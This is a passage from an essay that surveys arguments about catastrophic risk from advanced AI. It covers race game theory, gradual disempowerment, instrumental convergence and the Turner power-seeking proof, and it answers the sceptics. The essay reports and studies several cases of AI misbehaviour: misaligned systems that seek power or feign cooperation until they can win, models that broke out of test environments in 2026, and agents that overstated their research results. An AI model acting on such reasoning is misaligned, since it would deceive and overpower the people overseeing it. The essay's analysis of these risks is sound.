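Suppose that a second rusher raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 20%. If both developers rush, each can expect 40 − 0.2*L*. A careful developer facing a rusher still gets 9 − 0.1*L*, which is better once *L* exceeds 310. Above that figure, care is the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither developer needs to trust the other.

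The result therefore depends on how much risk each extra rusher adds. If the second rusher adds five percentage points, care becomes the best reply to a rusher when *L* passes 670. If it adds one point, *L* must pass 3,550, and if it adds nothing, no disaster is large enough to make care the best reply. The realistic figure depends on the kind of disaster. If the first superintelligence would determine the outcome for everyone, a second project adds little risk beyond making the first one hurry. If any one of several systems could escape or help someone build a weapon, each reckless project adds to the risk.

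Most published models resemble the first version of the game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study of two rival countries, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one country's acceleration creates all of the shared risk. They find a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared loss, and a game with two stable outcomes when it doesn't. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk.

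*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result for two sides deciding whether to build superintelligence at all. A 10% chance of disaster is enough to make mutual restraint stable if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. In a comment under the post, the teacher adds that restraint can become the only stable outcome if the loser's AI could also cause the disaster, much as in the 20% version above. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that accumulating risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

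### Liability, reputation and repeated dealings

Most industries could cause harm by cutting corners, and most have restraints, such as liability, that the simplest race models leave out. If only the developer that deploys an unsafe system has to pay for it, the payment does not cancel out, because the follower owes nothing. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be twice *D* to make a developer take everyone's losses into account.

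Nobody could pay for the harm of a global catastrophe, and no court would be left to enforce payment. Tan therefore proposes that developers hand over a large deposit in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. A smaller deposit would still deter developers somewhat. It would work best against disasters that society could survive, since a developer who believed the whole future was at stake might accept losing the money.

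Tan's other remedy is for the winner to share the prize. In the numerical example above, the loser would need about 48% of it for the racers' incentives to match the common interest. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, because a winner powerful enough to dominate everyone else could also break it. The sharing would therefore have to start before anyone won.

Reputation partly answers the argument that competition overrides caution. Customers avoid software that leaks their data or deletes their files, and skilled staff can leave a company they consider reckless. But this rewards the kinds of safety that customers notice. A system with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe next year may work well today, and its buyers could not tell it from a safer one. A reputation for responsibility can even give a developer a reason to race, if it concludes that it should be the one to win.

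Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly have a further reason for restraint, since each can punish the other's cheating later. Abraham and colleagues add repeated rounds to their game. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, both countries collect ordinary returns from AI, and if one accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

Suppose accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 40 and the shared loss is 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that the ordinary returns per round are 2 each if both countries are cautious, 1 each if both accelerate, and 3 for a country that accelerates alone. The threat of retaliation keeps both countries cautious if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, but not if it is 50%, because too few rounds are then likely to remain for retaliation to outweigh the gain from accelerating. Repeated dealings therefore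 restrain the countries while AGI seems distant but not as it gets close, which is when restraint matters most. An agreement that relies on goodwill would need firmer backing by then.

### Whether racing is in the racers' interest

The most direct objection is that those racing to build AGI have misjudged their own interests. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) address governments that want to reach AGI first. They start by accepting the main reason for racing, which is that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else.

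Even then, they argue, the winner would face dangers that it had made worse by hurrying. A rival might start a war to avoid losing. Someone might misuse the AI, or rapid disruptions might pile up until institutions failed. Solving alignment would not remove any of these dangers. Many of the remedies are political, and legislation and negotiation can't move as fast as engineering.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which do little good if competition prevents anyone from stopping when a system proves unsafe. If racing makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their work, before a more capable one replaces it.

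They also question whether winning the race would bring dominance. A small lead might not be enough to dominate a rival with nuclear weapons and slightly older AI. Large leads would be hard to keep, since a capable state can probably steal a model or sabotage the data centre that runs it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise all this in a series of payoff tables that start as a prisoner's dilemma and end as a stag hunt. They first cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, but racing is still the better choice. They then cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, which only makes it equal to the payoff for mutual restraint. Only the third step changes the game. In it, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation brings benefits of its own. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order depends on cooperation being both possible and valuable,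 which is much of what their opponents deny.

In every table, racing is still the better response to a rival that is certain to race, with a payoff of 2 rather than 0 in the first table and 1 rather than 0 in the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to such a rival. They think that no rival is certain to race, and that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. They also wrote in 2025 that no true race to AGI had begun, a judgement about the rivals' behaviour, which could change. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence imply that racing is extremely dangerous, and that the rivals face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

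This is a good argument against telling governments that they must race, but it is less reassuring as a forecast, because people act on the payoffs they expect. Two governments that wrongly expect a decisive advantage will race just as hard as two that are right. The actions of firms and states so far are better evidence of which beliefs prevail.

### When institutions no longer need people

Competition could also remove people from control without a disaster or a race to be first. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Votes and laws matter too, but they are backed by people's ability to strike, emigrate or refuse to obey.

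Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a ministry or an army is under similar pressure. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. Workers also lose bargaining power, because employers need less of the labour they could withhold. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated firms has more reason to please those firms than to please its citizens.

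Changes in one part of society then weaken the safeguards in another. Rich automated companies can pay for lobbying and persuasion, which produces laws that favour further automation. Citizens might ordinarily resist through politics or the press, but AI systems would by then be drafting the policies and writing much of what people read. Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI tried to seize power, which would be an existential catastrophe even if society did not collapse.

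Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), but focus more on the people at the top. They compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil can neglect schools and roads because its income does not depend on a productive population, and it has less need to give people a say in return for their taxes. They expect AI to have the same effect in every country where it replaces human work. Firms would replace junior employees first and then more senior ones, until the owners of AI had little economic reason to invest in anyone else. This could happen even if the AI systems were perfectly obedient. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to make it widely available.

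The comparison with oil is less secure than it looks. Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and its people have benefited greatly. Political scientists disagree about whether oil generally harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011, using records going back to 1800, that oil does not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil has hindered democracy since about 1980, after governments took over their oil industries and began to collect the profits themselves. If they are right, the effect of AI will depend heavily on who receives the income. Citizens who own a large share of that income would keep some of the leverage they lose as workers.

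Pensioners are another difficulty for both arguments. Most do no paid work, yet in many democracies the state pays them large sums and politicians are careful not to offend them. Votes and a general sense of obligation evidently have some influence. The reply is that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, under governments that still depend on those workers. Nobody has seen whether votes would still protect people when almost no one's labour is needed, including that of the police and soldiers who would have to enforce an election result.

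Both arguments therefore show why people's bargaining power would probably fall if AI took over most work, but not that every other protection would then fail. The slow pace would give people years to object, though they would have less leverage with each year of automation.

The arguments don't support the three fears equally. Extraction becomes more likely, because institutions that don't need people have little reason to leave them land and energy that machines could use. Lasting forced obedience becomes easier to impose, because a small group could seize power without many human helpers. But coerced labour becomes less likely, because hardly anyone would need human work.

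## The argument that a misaligned AI would seek power

According to the oldest argument for fearing advanced AI, even a well-meaning developer with no competitors could build a machine for a harmless purpose and lose control of it. The argument combines a claim about how fast machines might improve with claims about what goals they would pursue.

### Machines that design better machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control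 it.

Good's reasoning shows that each improvement in a machine could lead to another, but not how far or how fast this would go. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine's ability. If each later gain is half the size of the one before, the total gain never passes 20 points. If each gain is a tenth larger than the last, ability grows without limit, but how quickly depends on whether a redesign takes a week or ten years. Yudkowsky, who believes in the intelligence explosion, treats these growth rates as an open problem. The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that technology already helps to improve technology, and that a confident prediction of doom needs evidence that AI in particular would improve itself quickly.

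### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that high intelligence would not stop a machine from wanting something terrible. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on its final goals, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and so could a machine that wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

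The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an AI could have, not which it is likely to have. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that a machine trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. The thesis removes a reason to be confident that an AI's goals will be good, but it doesn't show that they will be bad.

Instrumental convergence is supposed to show why so many goals would be dangerous. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI would have certain "basic drives" unless its designers counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea into a list of means that would serve almost any goal:

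- **Survival.** An agent that still exists tomorrow can work towards its goal tomorrow.
- **Keeping its goals.** If someone changes what it wants, nobody may be left to pursue what it wants now.
- **Better thinking and better technology.** Both help it get more from whatever it has.
- **Resources.** Matter and energy are useful for nearly any project.

An agent with a modest goal might still seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to recheck the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything else it valued. A machine that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people while that was the best way to get more digits, then turn against them once it expected to get more without them. People could infer little from its earlier cooperation about whether it would continue to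 cooperate.

Bostrom qualifies the argument in ways that popular versions often leave out. An agent might change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might also find that extra resources are not worth the effort of acquiring them, particularly if rivals of similar strength already held them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later philosophy paper, rejects one item on the list, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

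### Why one failure might be final

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known recent version of the argument. They argue that engineers grow a modern AI rather than designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, to produce behaviour that scores better. Nobody writes the goals in, and any inner goal that produces the right behaviour during training can survive. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and sex. People later invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives, which let them satisfy those tastes without helping them leave descendants. The agent that ignored the moved coin went wrong in a similar way.

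The comparison with evolution is limited because developers can, to some extent, inspect an AI's aims, choose what it is taught and start again after a bad result, which evolution could not do. The comparison makes a mismatch between training and goals believable, but it does not show how large the mismatch would be.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's website, explains that the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe is indifference, not malice. Another page, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, draws a parallel with the horse population, which fell by over 80% from its peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses were useful, and others had owners who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think people could stay useful to a superintelligence, because it would find more efficient uses for the same matter and energy. People's survival would then depend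 on whether it cared about them, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider unlikely if developers race. This reasoning supports the fears of extraction and destruction but counts against the fear of coerced labour.

They think failure would be final because developers can safely study and correct an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them. Their methods must then work on the first system strong enough to do so, and if they don't, nobody will be able to try again. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

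The strength of this argument depends on how abruptly AI becomes strong enough to succeed. With gradual progress, some systems would presumably try to gain power too early and fail, and people could learn from that. The break-outs from test environments in the summer of 2026 were failures that people survived. The reply is that a more capable system would have reason to wait until it expected to win, so the failures people saw would come disproportionately from systems that were bad at judging their chances.

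### A small proof about staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts the argument in mathematical form. It models an agent that moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each and always follows the best plan for its rewards. The paper holds the layout of the states fixed, varies the rewards, and counts how often each choice is the best one.

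Suppose an agent can either switch off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in room A or room B. The three final states carry rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step, in some order, and the agent maximises its long-run average. There are six possible orders:

| Reward for being off | Reward in room A | Reward in room B | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Switch off |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Switch off |
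| 1 | 2 | 0 | Stay on, go to A |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Stay on, go to A |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Stay on, go to B |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Stay on, go to B |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six, and with ten rooms it would be best in ten out of eleven. This is because the agent's favourite state is more likely to be one of the many it can reach while running than the single state of being off, not because the agent fears death.

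The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If switching off is best in a given order, exchanging the rewards for being off and for room A makes staying on best. So at least as many orders favour staying on as favour switching off, and the orders that rank room B first add to those favouring staying on. The same reasoning works in larger environments if the final states reachable through one option include a relabelled copy of those reachable through the other. In the video game Pac-Man, it shows that most possible rewards favour avoiding immediate death, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

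Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the present state, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan starting there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The average is over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction at the front converts the total to a per-step figure. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that has switched off has a power of 1/2. An agent that can still choose between two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

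The best plan need not seek power, because gaining power can be a detour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the move towards more power is best for only a third of the possible rewards.

Turner and colleagues also state the limits of their result. It covers perfect plans in finite environments, whereas real systems learn imperfect plans and see only part of their surroundings. It counts every reordering of the rewards equally, though designers try to choose good rewards. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would gather resources at others' expense.

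### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that Bostrom and others conflate: that power would help an agent achieve most goals, that agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

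Against the theorem, Thorstad proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 20 states and the rest of the world has 10 rooms, the same counting favours Dreamland by two to one. Either this prediction is sound and there is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. The objection is convincing against treating the proof as a forecast, but weaker against the informal argument that a system can achieve more of its goals if it stays running, whatever the number of states.

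Thorstad also doubts that a trained agent's values could easily have been ordered differently. A person who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but having more crimes to choose from does not make the person more likely to commit one. That seems right for agents that have been successfully taught good values, but whether training works that well is in dispute.

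As evidence that it might, he asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the trials. This shows that a model can recognise an unstated exception, which early discussions of AI risk often assumed would be hard. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, because a system with a different goal could give the same answer.

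Gallow concedes more to the argument's proponents but still finds their conclusion too strong. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, with randomly chosen desires, and works out which choices she would probably make. He finds that she would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. For instance, if Sia could take today's prize or wait for other prizes on later days, she would probably wait, since today's is unlikely to be her favourite. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If Sia wanted only to bring someone milk quickly, she would be foolish to stop to develop advanced technology. Killing everyone might even leave her with fewer choices, because other agents create new decisions for her to make. He also warns that a choice can be more likely than the alternatives and still be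 very unlikely.

### When power would tempt almost any agent

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one option offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would give something up or take some risk to get it.

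Most real choices involve a trade-off, however, and it may then be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally does better with the first option, which makes a good outcome certain instead of 5/6 likely. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the second, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

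The uncertainty shrinks when near-absolute power is within reach, because such power would help with almost any goal. The agent would then hold back only if its prospects were already very good or trying would require a great sacrifice. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world of many rivals where even the strongest could not dominate. The argument for power-seeking is therefore fairly strong if one system could get far ahead of everyone else and much weaker if none could, which is why Good's intelligence explosion matters.

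### Weak goals, close goals and many systems

Grace thinks the argument assumes an unusually single-minded agent. A system could reliably tidy a house or make Walmart more profitable without looking for every conceivable way to do so. Buyers might prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Conquest is also a poor way to pursue most goals. Grace gives the example of her own wish for romance, which controlling the universe might in theory help her fulfill, but only with an absurd amount of effort. In 2022 she also suggested that customers might mostly want tools that don't pursue goals at all. That looks much less likely now that companies have built agents that work alone for long periods, but an agent can work on a task for days without having goals that extend to next year.

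Her other main argument is that an AI's values may be close enough to human ones. People's values differ too, and they don't usually regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single human value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that an AI that has learned from many photographs almost never leaves out the nose when it draws a face, though a child drawing from memory might. Values learned from examples might be similarly accurate.

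One answer is that producing a typical face is easier than searching for the most face-like image possible. Such an extreme search tends to find images that the system wrongly rates as face-like, and a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong values might similarly bring about outcomes that it wrongly rates as good. Grace herself concedes the more serious difficulty that training might produce a system that only pretends to share the intended values. Its real goals could then be almost anything.

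Many AI systems might also keep one another in check. If they had different owners and goals, each would have something to lose from another's bid for control. Grace does not make this argument directly, but she gives reasons to doubt that one system would surpass society. People owe their power mainly to shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and a machine somewhat cleverer than one person could not match that alone. The machine's earnings would normally go to its owners, and people might refuse to trust it with important work.

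This protection would be weaker if the systems were copies of one model. A developer can run a great many copies, so they would have the numbers that a single machine lacks, and they might all share the same faults. Systems from different developers would find it harder to conspire because they would need some way to trust each other. A method of verifying an AI's intentions would also help its human overseers. But even a stable balance among AI systems might protect only the systems, not people. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but says she cannot see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

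### Where the three arguments meet

The argument from misalignment, unlike the lineage argument, holds that makers will struggle to give an AI the aims they choose. The two overlap when a company trains an AI to increase revenue. Whether the system learns that goal exactly or in a distorted form, money and influence will probably help it pursue what it learned. Commercial training could also weaken the protections that Grace describes, because customers may pay for agents that persist through obstacles and plan months ahead, and those traits make power more useful to an agent.

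Competition adds to the danger by leaving less time to find faults in each generation of systems, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. Ending the race would give researchers more time, but even a single worldwide project without shareholders would have to find out whether its AI had the right goals before the AI became too powerful to correct.

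## The argument that the fears are overstated

Other sceptics go further than Grace. Some think AI will spread too slowly to overwhelm anyone, and some expect its progress to level off. Others deny that a machine could want power, or that intelligence would be enough to get it. Many also suspect that AI companies talk about doom because it is good for business. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, and some have held up much better over time than others.

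### How fast AI can spread

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), by two Princeton computer scientists, offers the fullest alternative to the fear of superintelligence. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should govern AI as they did those technologies, instead of treating it as a new species.

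They distinguish between invention of a technology, innovation, which turns it into useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products. In an example from a legal scholar's review in Jotwell, training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

Electric motors show how slowly a technology can spread. Factory owners at first swapped a central steam engine for a central electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI wherever mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine. They also doubt that exam scores are a good guide to a model's usefulness, since a model that passes the bar exam may still be unable to do most of a lawyer's work.

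This lets them answer the paperclip story by arguing that nobody would hand a factory to an untested machine. An AI would have to do well at less important work first, and one that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail there. But this answer works better against a clumsy AI than a patient one. Bostrom's machine that calculates the digits of pi would pass every trial, because it would cooperate with people for as long as it needed them.

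Slow adoption should give people time to react to job losses, or to an AI-run economy's demand for land and power, because mines and power stations take years to build. It protects people much less from harms that don't depend on adoption. The models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 did so while their developers were still testing them, and a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital has adopted AI. AI companies also face few of the usual delays in adopting AI, because they understand the tools, have strong reasons to use them, and don't need a regulator's permission to automate their own research.

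In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in their work had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They found this strange because a single product is weak evidence about changes that take decades. They describe their view and the belief in superintelligence as rival worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to its holders. This is a fair warning to both sides, but it doesn't identify what evidence would change anyone's mind.

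One of their predictions can be checked, and it has only narrowly held so far. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting political events. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In a separate comparison, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

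### Machines without a will of their own

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) that fears of AGI rest on mistakes about will and power. People build and train machines to meet objectives that people choose, so he regards a machine's misbehavior as an engineering fault rather than a sign that it has a will of its own. He also rejects the assumption that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited power over the physical world. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

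The point about will is true, but it does not refute the argument from misalignment. A chess program has no desires in the human sense, but it will still take an opponent's queen. The agent that ignored the moved coin also had an engineering fault, but its developers could notice and correct it. Developers might not be able to do that with a much more capable system.

Mueller's argument about power is stronger. Intelligence alone does not provide electricity or copper, and anyone who predicts a takeover should explain how the AI would turn good plans into control of physical things. But the AI would not need unlimited power to do great harm. It could hire people, deceive them or take over equipment already connected to the internet.

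Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions of this kind in academic work on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched the research indexes Scopus and Web of Science and got 233 results. They removed duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and whether it discussed the material and political conditions that AI depends on.

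They found that many of the papers cast AI as humanity's competitor, and that a considerable share linked the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or similar mental states. The papers often gave confident dates and probabilities. One paper by Dung, who later co-wrote the case against racing, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the papers discussed chips, electricity, investment or politics. Thorstad was an exception, arguing that physical limits and rising research costs would slow any runaway growth.

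Neglecting material conditions is a serious fault, because nobody can say how quickly AI will grow without considering what it needs to grow. It is harder to tell how common the other faults are, since Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many" or "some" instead of giving counts. Their sample also leaves out books, blogs and the AI companies' own research, though they acknowledge that most of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals. Even if many papers make a bad assumption, the conclusion may not depend on it. For example, neither Bostrom's argument nor the proof by Turner and colleagues requires the machine to be conscious.

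### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An intelligence explosion would require AI to keep speeding up AI research. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that nobody had seen this happen in the sixty years since Good described it, and that people rather than AI systems had thought of every major advance in AI design since 2023. Yearly spending on research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion in five years, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

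The exam figures are poor evidence that progress is slowing, because scores cannot exceed 100%. A model that improves from 80% to 90% halves its errors, and so does one that improves from 90% to 95%, but the second gain looks half as large. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. The best score on that index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November 2026 a new Anthropic model beat that trend.

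El Louadi also plots a smooth line of progress and points out that it has no sudden upturn. But he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a published formula that relates computing power to error, so it would have been smooth whether or not AI had begun to improve itself.

Sixty years without an intelligence explosion also don't show very much, since no machine could do any AI research for nearly all of that time. By the time El Louadi wrote, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system had found a way to cut the training time of the Gemini models it runs on by about 1%, which is a limited form of self-improvement but far from an explosion.

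By late 2026, AI was playing a serious part in its own development, and the claim that it doesn't was out of date. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the code its staff contributed in September. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An article from the University of Sydney argues that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. That is true in the narrow sense that a finished model does not redesign itself, but Good described a machine that helps to build a better one, and Claude now does that.

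Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may not speed up much. Suppose writing code takes half the time of a research project, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, so research moves about 1.8 times as fast. If AI wrote the code instantly, research would still move only twice as fast, because the other half of the time is spent choosing experiments, waiting for results and working out what they mean.

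AI has also begun to help choose experiments. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had the model Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended research tasks and draw conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. They compared it with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This matters because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run.

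Models have done worse when they had to invent a new method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method to match a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them, and they still did not fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

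These failures are the best current evidence for Newport's position. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that many key innovations are still missing. In his view, the companies avoid this problem by assuming that their models will supply them. One of his readers objected that between early 2026 and September, the best models had gone from scoring under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, to solving it completely. Another replied that such tests are self-contained puzzles. Epoch AI's task was much closer to real research, but it concerned a single method, and at the current pace models can improve a lot in a few months.

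Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not by itself produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Automated research would presumably make the fastest progress on skills that a computer can score, such as mathematics and programming, and might do little for skills like diplomacy. This is only partly reassuring, because hacking is also a skill that a computer can score.

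The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone within a few years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus writes that Coxon could report what people at the companies think, but that some of his claims were speculative or outside his expertise. The sceptics' strongest argument about growth is now that AI is speeding up research but has not been shown to be capable of supplying the ideas an explosion would need. That makes Coxon's deadline of 2030 look doubtful, but it is much weaker evidence about the decades after.

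### Whose interests the warnings serve

Several critics share O'Sullivan's view that talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour treats insiders' warnings of extinction as a bid for investment. The science writer Philip Ball makes the related argument in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of its own genius.

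The companies' staff have also asked for measures that would hurt sales. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. According to Fortune, Pachocki also favoured binding rules that might force every company to slow down. Self-interest may explain some support for regulation, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals, but it doesn't easily explain support for slowing the large companies themselves.

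Commercial motives are a good reason to discount Hubinger's 10%, which nobody else can check, but not a published experiment or a mathematical argument.

Ball's stronger point, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), is that people who work in AI are not gurus and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an authority on war, epidemics or how societies recover from disaster. But insiders have predicted the pace of AI itself better than Ball suggests. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had expected slightly too much progress, while the public and professional forecasters had expected far too little.

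### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

A warning can be sincere and still do damage by drawing attention away from more urgent problems. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, worries about data centres and AI weapons. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, believe that most of the people raising the alarm are sincere, but point out that legislatures and researchers can deal with only so many problems. Rules for one danger can also hinder work on another. For example, a ban on releasing models openly might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could protect monopolies and make AI harder for outsiders to inspect. One of the essay's four authors is a vice-president at Google, so the essay is not simply an attack on the industry.

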